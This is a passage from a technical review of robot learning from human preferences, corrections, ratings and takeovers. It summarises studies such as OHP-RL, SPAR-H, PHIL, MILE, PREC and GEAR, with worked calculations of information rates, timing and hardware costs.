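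### Combining comparisons with a success reward

OHP-RL adds comparisons to ordinary reinforcement learning on a physical Franka arm. A critic, Q(s, a), estimates the future reward after each action. It learns from every action the arm carries out, including the operator's. Because early successes are rare, Mo and colleagues also use the operator's overrides to guide the policy. They minimise

$$L = \beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a-a_h\rVert - \lVert a-a_r\rVert\big)$$

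where a is the current policy's action and β(s) is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the guidance.

This loss uses distances instead of the logistic function, and it gives the policy a direction more than a target. If the policy proposed no sideways movement and the operator moved the arm 1 centimetre to the left, moving either 1 or 2 centimetres left gives the lowest possible loss. The success reward has to determine which is better.

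A small network learns the gate. In states where the operator intervened, the network's training target is the logistic function of Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a). If the critic rates the operator's action at 0.8 and the policy's at 0.3, the target is 0.62, and it falls to 0.5 once the critic rates the two actions equally. In states the robot handled without help, training pushes the gate towards 0, so the guidance fades where it is no longer needed.

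After training, the arm worked without help on three tasks:

| Method | Use of the operator's corrections | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitation only | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Extra data for reinforcement learning | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | Imitation alongside reinforcement learning | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HACO | Comparisons through the critic, no success reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
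| PVP, modified | Comparisons through the critic | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| OHP-RL | Comparisons applied to the policy | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL's clearest advantage was in pushing the ball, where friction and the point of contact make the result hard to predict. On the sandbag, it performed about as well as SILRI. The percentages are all even numbers, which suggests 50 trials each. If so, the two methods' sandbag results differ by one trial.

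Comparisons alone were not enough. HACO almost always failed, and when Mo and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning objective from the policy's training, OHP-RL pressed the bell in only 34% of trials. It succeeded in 76% of trials with the gate fixed at 0.5, and in 100% with a learned gate whose target was always 0.5. The full method also succeeded in every trial, but the arm took 2.4 seconds instead of 3.0. Letting the guidance fade seems to have mattered more for success than using the critic to set the target.

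Mo and colleagues also tested cruder corrections on the sandbag task. The operator only moved the arm away from danger, not towards a good path. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. This supports the idea that learning from comparisons tolerates imprecise corrections better than imitation does, although the evidence comes from only one task.

### Following a river with two training signals

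*Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both the direct route and the reward model. Its method, SPAR-H, trains a drone to follow a river using a camera. The program marks the water in each image on a 16-by-16 grid. A network with memory processes the grids, because a single image does not show whether the drone has already visited that stretch of river. At each step, the policy chooses one of three options each for vertical, turning, forward-backward and sideways movement.

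A human overseer overrides proposals that are unsafe or clearly inefficient. Each override gives one comparison, which SPAR-H uses twice:

1. It applies the logistic loss directly to the policy's probabilities in the state where the override happened.
2. It trains a reward model on the same comparison. The policy then learns from the predicted rewards on the steps that nobody overrode. A limit blocks this second kind of update wherever the policy has already moved too far from its previous version.

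In simulation, the overseer overrode 144 of 846 steps (17%) across five runs. The direct loss can use only those steps, while the reward model uses the other 702.

All the methods trained on these same five runs, which came from one unimproved policy. The final policies were tested from the same five starting positions. SPAR-H had the highest average reward and the smallest spread, and the direct loss on its own came second. Both beat HG-DAgger and IWR, which suggests that the rejected action contains useful information. But another method, adapted from direct preference optimisation for language models, did poorly. In tests after each of the five training runs, SPAR-H gained more than IWR only three times. Because the final tests reused the training positions, and there were only five, the simulation gives limited evidence about how the methods would do on a new river.

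Wang and colleagues flew the physical drone along about 1.7 kilometres of the Wabash River in Indiana. They started with the policy trained in simulation and made five flights, each on one battery, totalling 377 steps. SPAR-H retrained the policy every ten steps using the latest overrides. The overseer intervened most towards the end of the first two flights, when errors in detecting the water beyond a bridge made the drone turn back and forth. In the fifth flight, the drone passed a highway without help despite similar errors.

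The policy changed on the drone during deployment, which is rare among the studies so far, but Wang and colleagues flew no other method for comparison. The flights also seem to have covered successive stretches of river, so some of the drop in overrides could come from easier stretches or a more tolerant overseer.

### Turning live ratings into comparisons

People can also give feedback during a run without touching the controls. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people continuously rating simulated agents from −1 to 1. The agents bowled, searched for treasure or played hide-and-seek in sessions of five or ten minutes.

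The ratings drifted as people came to expect more. Someone might rate aimless exploration at 0.4 early on and at −0.2 ten minutes later. A model that predicts ratings would have to fit both numbers for the same behavior. Pref-GUIDE compares only moments within the same five seconds, so a shift that affects all the ratings in that window cancels out. Ten ratings give 45 pairs to compare. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the program records a tie.

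These comparisons train a reward model, which continues to guide the agent after the person leaves. In all three games, this worked better than predicting ratings when the feedback came from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse on the treasure search. A second version, which combined the 50 people's reward models by vote on each pair, did best overall. It also did better than the hand-written reward for progress in the two games that had one. The study involved no physical robot and no takeovers. It gives evidence that comparing nearby moments helps when a rater's standards drift, and that combining many people's judgments helps when some raters are careless or erratic.

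### One signal, several reasons

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug past a lamp. The policy's next action is to go straight, but the supervisor takes over and steers left. The log then contains a preference for "left" over "straight", regardless of why the supervisor steered left.

If the supervisor reacted late, the mistake was an earlier turn towards the lamp, and steering left only corrects for it. The comparison then penalizes the wrong action. A cautious supervisor might take over even though the mug would have cleared the lamp. If they always want that much room, the comparison is correct, but if they misjudged the distance, the robot learns a needless detour. A third supervisor might be in a hurry and object only to the robot's speed, but the robot may learn a new route from the comparison.

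*Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) builds such differences into scripted users of simulated robots. Some take over when a robot heads for the gap they dislike in a wall, and one of them also takes over when the robot moves too fast. Another wants objects just outside the goal area, so a robot that learns from this user fails the task.

Real takeovers can be almost as hard to interpret. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, and a separately trained critic estimated how quickly each action would lead to success. By these estimates, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. At the top of this range, a correction carries about 0.12 bit of information about which action is faster, and at the bottom almost none. Some of these apparent errors may be real preferences, since a person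 may move gently on purpose even though it takes longer.

Just before a takeover, the robot's current action was about as good as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled. People were apparently reacting to the stall, so a comparison with the robot's latest proposed action may miss what bothered them. A model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for a model based on the current action, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted actually happened.

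Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try. Their method adds a small bonus to the reward for the person's actions and lightly imitates them, without forming comparisons. An ordinary critic would spread the bonus back to the states before the takeover, and the robot would learn to get into situations that need correction. The method prevents this with a second critic trained without the bonus.

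On three tasks with a physical Franka arm and one supervisor, the approach had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the rival methods. It was then applied to a pretrained policy for a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials, while imitation combined with reinforcement learning never succeeded.

### Early and late takeovers on a physical arm

Showing the person what the robot is about to do can make a takeover less ambiguous. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave the operator of a physical Franka arm a headset that displayed the next 1.5 seconds of planned movement. During a takeover, the headset showed a new plan every half second. The program paired each plan the operator declined with the movement that followed, and treated the last plan before the operator let go as accepted.

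With five episodes of corrections, this method, PHIL, raised average success from HG-DAgger's 44.0% to 70.3%. With a pretrained vision-language-action policy, the figures were 57.8% and 76.9%. However, PHIL used early corrections made with the headset, while HG-DAgger used corrections made without it, often after a mistake. A further test separated the effect of timing from that of the training method, with 25 trials for each result:

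| Training and corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, without preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Imitation, with preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Imitation, mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Comparisons, without preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Comparisons, with preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Comparisons, mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

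Comparisons helped only when the operator had seen the plan. Without the preview, comparisons did slightly worse than imitation, and with mixed corrections they failed badly. Jiang and colleagues do not explain this failure, but early and late corrections may contradict each other, since a late one may begin by backing away from the object that an early one moves towards. Each kind came from a single set of five episodes, so an unusual set could have distorted the averages. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to treat all takeovers as the same kind of preference.

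How the operator takes over also affects the data. *ROVE* (2026), which treats corrections to humanoid robots as mixed in quality, cites earlier work on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover caused abrupt jumps. As a result, the first recorded movements may not be what the operator intended.

### What silence means

Most of the time, the supervisor does nothing. Xia and colleagues count this as approval, apart from the ten steps before a takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead estimate how likely the person would have been to intervene:

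$$p = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_r)] - c\big)$$

Here a_h is the action the person would take, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c is the effort of taking over. The expected value in the middle depends on what the person thinks the robot will do, since they cannot see its next action. A person may leave a slightly worse action alone because correcting it isn't worth the effort.

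With c = 1, a person takes over with probability 0.31 if their own action would be better than the robot's by 0.5, and with probability 0.84 if it would be better by 2. The person is therefore about 4.4 times as likely not to take over in the first case (0.69 against 0.16), so not taking over is moderate evidence that the robot is doing reasonably well.

*MILE* assumes that the person is watching. If they are watching only with probability q, the probability of silence becomes 1 − qp. With q = 0.5, silence is only about 1.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second, and if nobody is watching, silence gives no information about the robot. A program that ignores this will draw overconfident conclusions from long uninterrupted stretches, when attention is also most likely to wander.

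Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method on a physical WidowX arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole. The program imitated the person's corrections and also learned from when the person did and did not intervene. After four rounds of three runs each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while methods based on imitation barely improved. In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network without this structure. These results are good evidence that the timing of takeovers is worth modelling. But Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. They also assume that people predict the robot's behaviour correctly, so they showed participants three runs beforehand to help them do so.

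### Takeovers compared with ranking afterwards

None of these studies tested takeovers against rankings on the same task, but their numbers allow a rough comparison. A person who spends three to five seconds on each comparison of short clips and is wrong one time in ten provides about 6 to 11 bits of information per minute. Comparing whole physical runs is much slower, because with 20-second runs a judge could give at most three answers a minute.

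PHIL produces up to two pairs for each second of a takeover, so a supervisor who controls the robot for a fifth of the time would provide up to about 24 pairs a minute. If 70% of them are right, as in the best case in *Q-OIL*, they carry less than 3 bits of information in total, and the overlap between successive pairs reduces this further. Live ratings produce more pairs, but the 45 pairs in a Pref-GUIDE window all follow from one ranking of ten moments, which carries at most 22 bits.

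This calculation leaves out the main advantage of a takeover, which is that it also shows the robot something it could do. When the robot is rewarded only for success, even a clumsy correction that reaches the goal can save it a lot of blind searching. Someone ranking failed runs cannot show it how to reach the goal. A takeover can also prevent an accident, although physical safety limits can prevent some accidents too.

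Takeovers require more skill than ranking because the person has to steer the robot. The eight people in the *Q-OIL* study were familiar with remote control, but their corrections still implied a path to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for full human demonstrations.

The supervisor also has to pay attention the whole time. In the longest simulated river run, the supervisor had to watch 456 steps to make 22 corrections. Someone ranking recordings can pause or replay a clip, so getting distracted only delays their answer. If a supervisor gets distracted, the lack of a correction may be recorded as approval.

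## Collecting usable judgments from people

People who rank recordings see the robot only through a screen, and the view on that screen may change their answers.

### Headset, monitor or the robot itself

In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people compare simulated runs of a small wheeled robot driving past obstacles and a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs of runs three times, once in a virtual-reality headset, once in a video from above and once in a video from the standing person's position. The interfaces and the pairs came in random order. Participants watched the two runs one after the other, could not replay them and had to pick one.

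On average, a participant's answers in any two interfaces agreed on 67% to 69% of the pairs, while random answers would agree on 50%. The researchers conclude that preferences change with the interface. But nobody judged a pair twice in the same interface, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. If each answer had a 19% chance of being a mistake, two sets of answers would agree on 69% of the pairs even if the interface made no difference. Answers from the two videos also agreed with each other no more often than either set agreed with answers from the headset, which fits this explanation.

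When a participant's answers differed between the headset and the flat screen, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths on the flat screen, which sometimes took the robot closer to the person. This is plausible, since a headset gives a better sense of distance, but de Heuvel and colleagues did not test the pattern for statistical significance.

For each interface, they also trained one policy in simulation on people's answers. The headset policy kept the most distance from the person, 1.33 metres at the closest point, compared with 1.28 for the first-person video, 1.20 for the view from above and 1.25 for a policy trained without human answers. The first-person policy took the longest and most curved paths, even though people had preferred shorter, straighter paths in that view than in the headset. With only one policy per interface, these differences could be due to chance.

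Participants felt more confident using the headset, and 81% ranked it the most useful interface, though neither result shows that their answers were more accurate. Still, de Heuvel and colleagues sensibly recommend using one interface throughout a project.

Video can also lose some of the impression a physical robot makes in person. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), changes to an arm's movement affected how lifelike and intelligent it seemed to people in the same room, but these differences disappeared on video. A faster withdrawal still changed what video viewers thought the arm intended. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) cites earlier work that found strong agreement between live and video trials in which a robot approached a person. Neither result comes from people ranking a robot's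 runs. Video is probably good enough for judging whether a robot folded the shorts, but less reliable for judging whether its movements feel threatening.

### Helping judges notice what matters

Even with a clear view, people may miss details or not know what to look for. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) had 12 people each compare 36 pairs of simulated videos in which a robot arm moved a can into a bin. This took them 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair, compared with three to five seconds for the short clips used in 2017.

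All 12 participants put safety or efficiency first, but many struggled to turn that priority into a rule. One participant first treated knocking the can over as a serious fault, then saw the robot pick up a fallen can and changed their mind. A reward model would treat that person's answers from before and after the change as coming from one fixed preference. Participants also cared about some things they couldn't see in the videos, such as contact force and power use.

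The researchers then built an interface that begins with very different pairs, so that judges see the range of behaviour early. It also marks key moments, highlights unusual features of each run and monitors the judge's consistency. In a study with 42 people, each judging 105 pairs, those who used it gave more consistent answers than those who used a conventional interface. They took longer, but their mental effort was not significantly higher. The greater consistency is useful, but it may partly reflect the highlighting, which could steer everyone towards the features that the designers chose to measure.

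A simpler way to improve people's judgments is to ask them to give reasons. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), people compared videos of two policies run from the same simulated starting conditions and explained each choice in writing. The researchers found that requiring an explanation made the answers more accurate.

### Comparisons, ties, rankings and ratings

The form of the answer limits how much a robot can learn from it. The table gives the maximum, which assumes that every possible answer is equally likely and that the person makes no mistakes:

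| Answer | Runs to watch | Bits per answer | Bits per run watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Better, worse or tie | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Full ranking of five runs | 5 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| One to five stars | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

By this measure, ratings look best. They are also quicker to give than comparisons. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people judging simulated runs gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. For one simulated robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the paired videos looked similar. Participants liked both formats equally.

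A rating is useful only if three stars mean the same thing throughout the session. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) points out that people have to keep such a scale in working memory, where it can shift. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to simulated runs that had earned similar rewards, but policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on scripted ratings. Some of the differences in people's ratings may not have been mistakes, since people may value qualities that the reward leaves out.

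People can rank options without using a fixed scale. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people ranked sets of signals for a Kuri robot, and the program split each ranking into all the pairwise comparisons it implied. A ranking of five gives ten comparisons, and if someone puts the best run last by mistake, four of them are wrong. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes another option, which is to pass the rankings directly to a search algorithm such as CMA-ES without estimating utility.

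Judging several runs together, rather than two at a time, may save time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users gave feedback on simulated tasks for 21 minutes with each of two interfaces, one for comparing groups of runs and one for comparing pairs. Policies trained with the group interface earned 60.9% more reward on average and did better in seven of ten sessions. If the interfaces were equally good, one of them would do better in at least seven sessions about a third of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

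People use a tie option when they have one. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared 495 pairs of videos of successful physical robot runs on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 meant no preference. The reported win rates imply that they called a tie about 13% of the time.

People may press a tie button because both runs are equally good, because both failed, or because they can't tell what happened. Only the first two reasons give information about the utility. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) offered "I don't know" as an answer for robot tasks, and Merk and colleagues replaced the pairs that their judge could not tell apart but kept the ties. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell" would distinguish ties from uncertainty.

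### Untrained users and a ball in a cup

In 2018, researchers at Bielefeld University and SoftBank Robotics Europe tested whether people with little or no experience with robots could teach a physical one through ratings alone. Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall, had to swing a ball on a string and catch it in a cup. The 26 participants, aged 19 to 70, were told the goal of the game but not how the robot learned or how to rate it. They rated each attempt from one to five stars on the robot's tablet.

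Pepper started from a movement that a person had taught it by guiding its arm. This movement swung the ball too far. CMA-ES then adjusted 150 numbers that shaped the movement. It tried ten variations at a time, ranked them by their star ratings and moved towards the better ones, for 80 attempts in all. In 15 other sessions, the score came from two cameras that measured how far the ball missed the cup.

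The researchers compared the two groups on five measures, including the number of catches and the final distance from the cup, and found no significant difference, though with so few sessions they could have missed a moderate one. Of the 26 sessions taught by people, 17 succeeded, six settled too early on an inferior movement, and three failed. Two of the 15 camera sessions also failed, so human feedback was not the only cause of failure.

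How people used the stars mattered a great deal. All 15 who said they rated the distance between ball and cup succeeded, while the four who rated each attempt against the previous one all ended up with an inferior movement. If the ball misses by 30, 20, 10 and then 12 centimetres, someone rating distance might give 1, 2, 4 and 4 stars, while someone rating improvement might give 3, 4, 4 and 2. From the improvement ratings, CMA-ES would rank the 12-centimetre miss below the 30-centimetre one. Those ratings would have been useful if the program had treated them as comparisons.

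Several participants had trouble rating at the start because they did not know how good or bad the attempts could get. Others complained that the movements all looked the same, and some gave a whole batch the same rating, which gave the algorithm no indication of how to improve. People also expected each rating to affect the next attempt, so they were surprised when Pepper caught the ball and then missed again while the algorithm was still working through its batch. Several wanted to give spoken advice, such as telling the robot to use more momentum.

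People judged near misses better than the cameras did. When a ball hit the rim and bounced away, the tracking program recorded a wide miss, but people saw and heard how close it had been and usually rated it highly.

### Learning from what people do anyway

A person working alongside a robot may have little time to give star ratings or press buttons. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore also used the person's own work as feedback. A physical Franka arm passed ingredients to 21 people, who each assembled three pizzas. Participants chose a preference from a list, such as the order of ingredients or how many could be on the work surface at once. They could press one button to approve the robot's action and another to reject it.

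The implicit signal was the person's choice of what to do next. If both cheese and sauce are within reach and the person adds the cheese, they probably prefer cheese first, and the robot should pass it first too. The program represents each choice with the Bradley-Terry model, extended to more than two options. An action's utility combines progress on the pizza with the person's preferences. The researchers used a practice pizza to estimate how reliably each participant's actions followed this utility.

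A button press works similarly. Approval counts the robot's action as better than its alternatives, while rejection means only that some other action would have been better. The program looks for the preference weights that best explain both kinds of evidence:

| Feedback used | Error in preference weights | Robot actions in conflict with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 46.6% |
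| Person's actions only | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

Using the person's actions together with the buttons reduced both the error and the conflicts compared with using the buttons alone. Compared with using the actions alone, it reduced the error but slightly increased the conflicts. Candon and colleagues urge caution because the overall effect on the error was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In their simulations, where scripted people made ten pizzas and judged every robot action, using both signals reduced the error from about 0.25 to 0.15.

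The researchers inferred the preferences from recordings after the session, so the robot did not adapt during it and nobody judged whether the robot had become a better partner. The method also assumes that people are free to act on their preferences. Someone who wants cheese first may use the sauce anyway if that is all the robot has passed them.

Browsing can provide another form of implicit feedback. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* also learns from the robot behaviours people choose to explore while designing signals for the Kuri robot.

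### Fatigue, memory and changing standards

Long sessions make all of these answers less reliable. Lyu and colleagues concluded from their interviews that people tire when they compare many pairs and that their labels may get worse. People working with a robot may also stop answering. Candon, Zhou and colleagues note in *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration* that people may give less feedback as an interaction goes on. In the pizza study, a small tabletop robot occasionally reminded participants to use the buttons.

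Like the exoskeleton wearers at Caltech, people who ranked movements of a Blossom robot and a JACO arm in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) had trouble remembering earlier ones. Participants in a pilot study asked for a way to refer back to them, so the researchers added a box for this to the interface. A robot that compares each run with the best so far could likewise replay the old run on video, but people would then be comparing a live view with a recorded one.

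People's standards also shift, as they did in *Pref-GUIDE*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) questions the usual assumption that people have stable preferences that exist before they are measured. It lists influences known from research on recommender systems, including the order in which options appear and whether the wording presents a choice as a gain or a loss.

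Repeating some pairs later in a session would show how consistent a judge is. A judge who picks the wrong option at random one time in ten should give the same answer to 82% of repeated pairs. At 26 seconds each, 20 repeats would take about nine minutes, but the measured agreement would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. So 20 repeats can be enough to detect that a judge has stopped paying attention, but not to detect a small decline in consistency.

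### When users want different things

Some disagreement remains no matter how carefully people answer. Wearers of the Atalante exoskeleton had opposite preferences about balance, so more accurate answers would not have made them agree.

Combining everyone's answers works if people share a goal and differ only in their mistakes. If half the users want a delivery robot to pass them quickly and half want it to pass slowly, their answers cancel out. A reward model trained on the pooled answers then scores both speeds equally, and the policy may settle on a medium speed that neither group asked for. If 70% want it to pass quickly, the model scores fast passing higher, and the robot passes the other 30% faster than they want.

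Using a separate model for each person avoids this, but each model has to learn from very few answers, and there are many policies to check. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point out that in the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for every user. Their method, Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), learns a small number of rewards, each for a group of people with similar tastes.

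Users label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing them. PREC then works as follows:

1. It pools everyone's clips, ignores the labels and trains a network to predict how each action changes the robot's state. This gives all users a common description of behaviour that wrong labels cannot distort.
2. It creates K reward models on top of this description, where the company or hospital deploying the robots chooses K.
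3. It assigns each user to the model that best explains their labels, allowing for a fixed prior probability for each group.
4. It retrains each model, mainly on the labels of its own group, and returns to step 3. After eight rounds, it trains one policy for each model from recorded data.

For step 3, model k averages its predicted rewards over a clip to get a score R̂ₖ, and the probability of a "good" label is the logistic function of that score. The product of the probabilities the model gives to a user's actual labels measures how well it fits that user. If one model gives each label a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.6, the first model's product is about 2,200 times as large after 50 labels. After ten labels, the ratio is less than 5, so a new user would still have to label a fair number of clips before PREC could reliably match them to a model.

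In step 4, a model trained only on its own group could learn the quirks of a few people. PREC therefore gives users outside the group a weight of 0.05 instead of zero:

$$\omega_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if user } i \text{ belongs to group } k \\ 0.05 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With 30 users who each give 50 labels, a group of four has 200 labels of its own. The other 1,300 labels together count as much as 65 more from the group, which makes the model more stable while the group's own labels keep most of the influence.

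Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users, who gave 50 or 100 labels each. The script scored every clip on three qualities, such as posture and energy efficiency, and each user weighted them differently. With accurate labels, PREC with three or five groups did better than both a single shared policy and individual models on all four robots. This was true for average satisfaction, for the least satisfied 30% of users and for a measure that penalises inequality. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

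PREC also grouped similar users more accurately than methods that first modelled each person separately. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly the groups are separated, it scored 0.64 with two groups, compared with 0.62 for the best other method, and 0.54 with five groups, compared with 0.27. Pooling labels apparently helps most when the program must make fine distinctions.

These users may have been easier to group than real ones, because they all cared about the same three qualities and never changed their standards. If real users each care about something different, no small set of rewards would suit them all. Kim and colleagues leave testing PREC with real people's preferences and on physical robots to future work.

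## Time, resets, wear and safety on hardware

When a physical robot learns from human preferences, someone has to wait for each run, return the robot to its starting position and deal with anything it breaks. These demands often limit learning more than the amount of feedback people are willing to give.

### A time budget

Suppose a run takes 20 seconds, the person's answer takes 10 and a reset takes 30. If the person compares each new run with the best run so far, a comparison takes a minute, so 30 comparisons take 30 minutes and 1,000 take about 17 hours. If the robot instead performs two new runs for each comparison, it also needs a second reset, and 30 comparisons take 55 minutes.

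In general, n comparisons take

$$T = n\,\big[(k+m)(t_{\text{run}}+t_{\text{reset}}) + t_{\text{answer}}\big]$$

where k is the number of new runs the person watches per question and m is the number of runs the robot performs unwatched between questions.

| Arrangement | One comparison | 30 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new run | 60 s | 30 min | 17 h |
| Two new runs | 110 s | 55 min | 31 h |
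| One new run, answer during the reset | 50 s | 25 min | 14 h |
| One new run of only 10 seconds | 50 s | 25 min | 14 h |
| One new run, no reset | 30 s | 15 min | 8 h |
| One new run and 70 unwatched ones | 59 min | 30 h | 41 days |

The last row uses the number of unjudged executions from the simulated maze of 2011, and it has a much larger effect than any other change. The e-puck avoided these executions because the researchers gave it a table of what its actions do. Choosing questions carefully reduces n, and cutting a run into short clips lets the person answer several questions about it without another reset.

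Testing also takes robot time. Cao and colleagues report 18 success rates for their physical arm and describe each as an average over 20 runs of five trained policies. That makes 1,800 runs, or 25 hours at 50 seconds each, although nobody gave a single comparison on the hardware. (Some of the percentages, such as 33.3%, fit 60 runs better than 100, which would mean 15 hours.)

### Runs that do not repeat

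A simulator can restore exactly the same starting conditions, but a physical robot starts a few millimetres off, its wheels slip differently and the ball takes another path. Comparing two runs is therefore an imperfect way to compare two policies.

Suppose policy A is better than policy B by 0.1 on average, but the quality of each policy's runs varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a run of A beats a run of B only 76% of the time, so even a perfect judge favours the worse policy in about one comparison in four. Comparing the average of three runs of each policy raises the 76% to 89%, but takes three times as much robot time.

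As runs accumulate, the best one so far is also more likely to have been lucky. If 30 equally good policies perform one run each, the best of those runs will be about 0.2 above average. A new policy that is better by 0.1 then has only about a 15% chance of beating it. Rerunning the winning policy from time to time would expose a lucky run.

Mo and colleagues report that randomness in the real world can significantly disturb their estimates of future reward. Their robot arm tended to succeed more often on tasks where success was clearly recognisable in its camera images than on tasks with more variable outcomes.

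A draining battery and worn actuators cause a different problem because they change the robot gradually. Suppose a robot covers 2 metres per run on a full battery and 1.9 metres on a low one. A new policy that is 3% faster covers about 1.96 metres late in the session and loses to the best run from the start. The person judges the runs correctly, but the program ranks the two policies wrongly. Repeating the new policy on the low battery doesn't fix this, but rerunning the old favourite alongside it does, which is a good reason to make two new runs for each question.

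Differences between nominally identical robots can cause the same problem. If one robot pulls slightly to the left, a policy that drives it straight will make another robot curve to the right. Comparing runs from different robots therefore confuses differences between policies with differences between robots, unless every policy is run on every robot. Final success rates don't show how large these effects are. Running one fixed policy on every robot at the start and end of a session would give an estimate with little extra work.

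Delay is another problem that may not show up in simulation, because a simulator can pause while the person thinks. If a robot makes five decisions a second and the person takes one second to react to a mistake, the program may attribute the mistake to an action five steps too late. Answers about recordings avoid this problem, but the policy may have changed by the time they arrive. They are then still correct for the recorded runs but less useful for deciding what to change now.

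### GEAR: practice without waiting

In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) tried to remove both resets and waiting for human feedback. Their system, GEAR, lets a physical robot practise continuously while people answer questions online whenever they like. The robot alternates between going to a goal and returning to its start, so each attempt begins roughly where the last one ended.

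People compare two states the robot has visited instead of two runs. They say which is closer to the goal, or that they can't judge. GEAR uses the answers to guide exploration:

1. It fits a distance d(s, g) from state s to goal g, using the Bradley-Terry model with −d as the utility.
2. It takes a sample of visited states and drops those the robot probably cannot reach from its current position. A state counts as reachable if journeys like that are common enough in the robot's own data.
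3. It draws a subgoal from the remaining states, with probability proportional to exp(−d). If two remain, at distances 1 and 2, it picks the nearer one 73% of the time.
4. The robot heads for the subgoal and then explores at random from there.
5. The policy learns from every journey. Whatever state the robot reached, the program treats that state as the goal and trains the policy to copy the actions that led there.

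The policy learns from paths the robot actually took, so a wrong answer makes the robot explore in the wrong place but doesn't directly reward bad behaviour. The second step matters because nobody frees the robot if it gets stuck. HuGE, an earlier method, skipped this step, and in simulation without resets it often chose subgoals that left the robot trapped.

Balsells and colleagues tested GEAR on two physical robots:

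| | TurtleBot | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive between opposite corners of a furnished room | Push a bowl between opposite corners of an arena |
| Remote-controlled runs supplied first | About 10 | 10 |
| Comparisons | 453 | 200 |
| People answering | 40 | 22 |
| Training time | 8 hours | 1 hour |

According to Balsells and colleagues, both robots learned their tasks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, gave the comparisons, and the policies trained on data from the physical robots. Balsells and colleagues tested GEAR against rival methods in simulation, with scripted answers, and it did best.

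The workers needed about two minutes for 12 questions, or ten seconds each. The 453 answers for the TurtleBot therefore took about 76 minutes of people's time, spread over eight hours. In the illustrative budget, 453 comparisons of whole runs would take 7.6 hours, so GEAR didn't obviously save robot time on this task. Its advantage was that nobody had to sit next to the robot to answer questions. The Franka's 200 comparisons would take 3.3 hours in the same budget, but GEAR finished in one hour.

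In simulation, asking less often reduced the total number of answers but lengthened the practice. At 50 cents for 12 questions, an answer costs about 4 cents, so asking more and practising less probably makes sense on most physical robots. The workers' mistakes seem manageable. In a simulated navigation test, the researchers used control questions to exclude 12 of 78 workers, and the remaining non-experts' answers trained the policy about as well as experts' answers.

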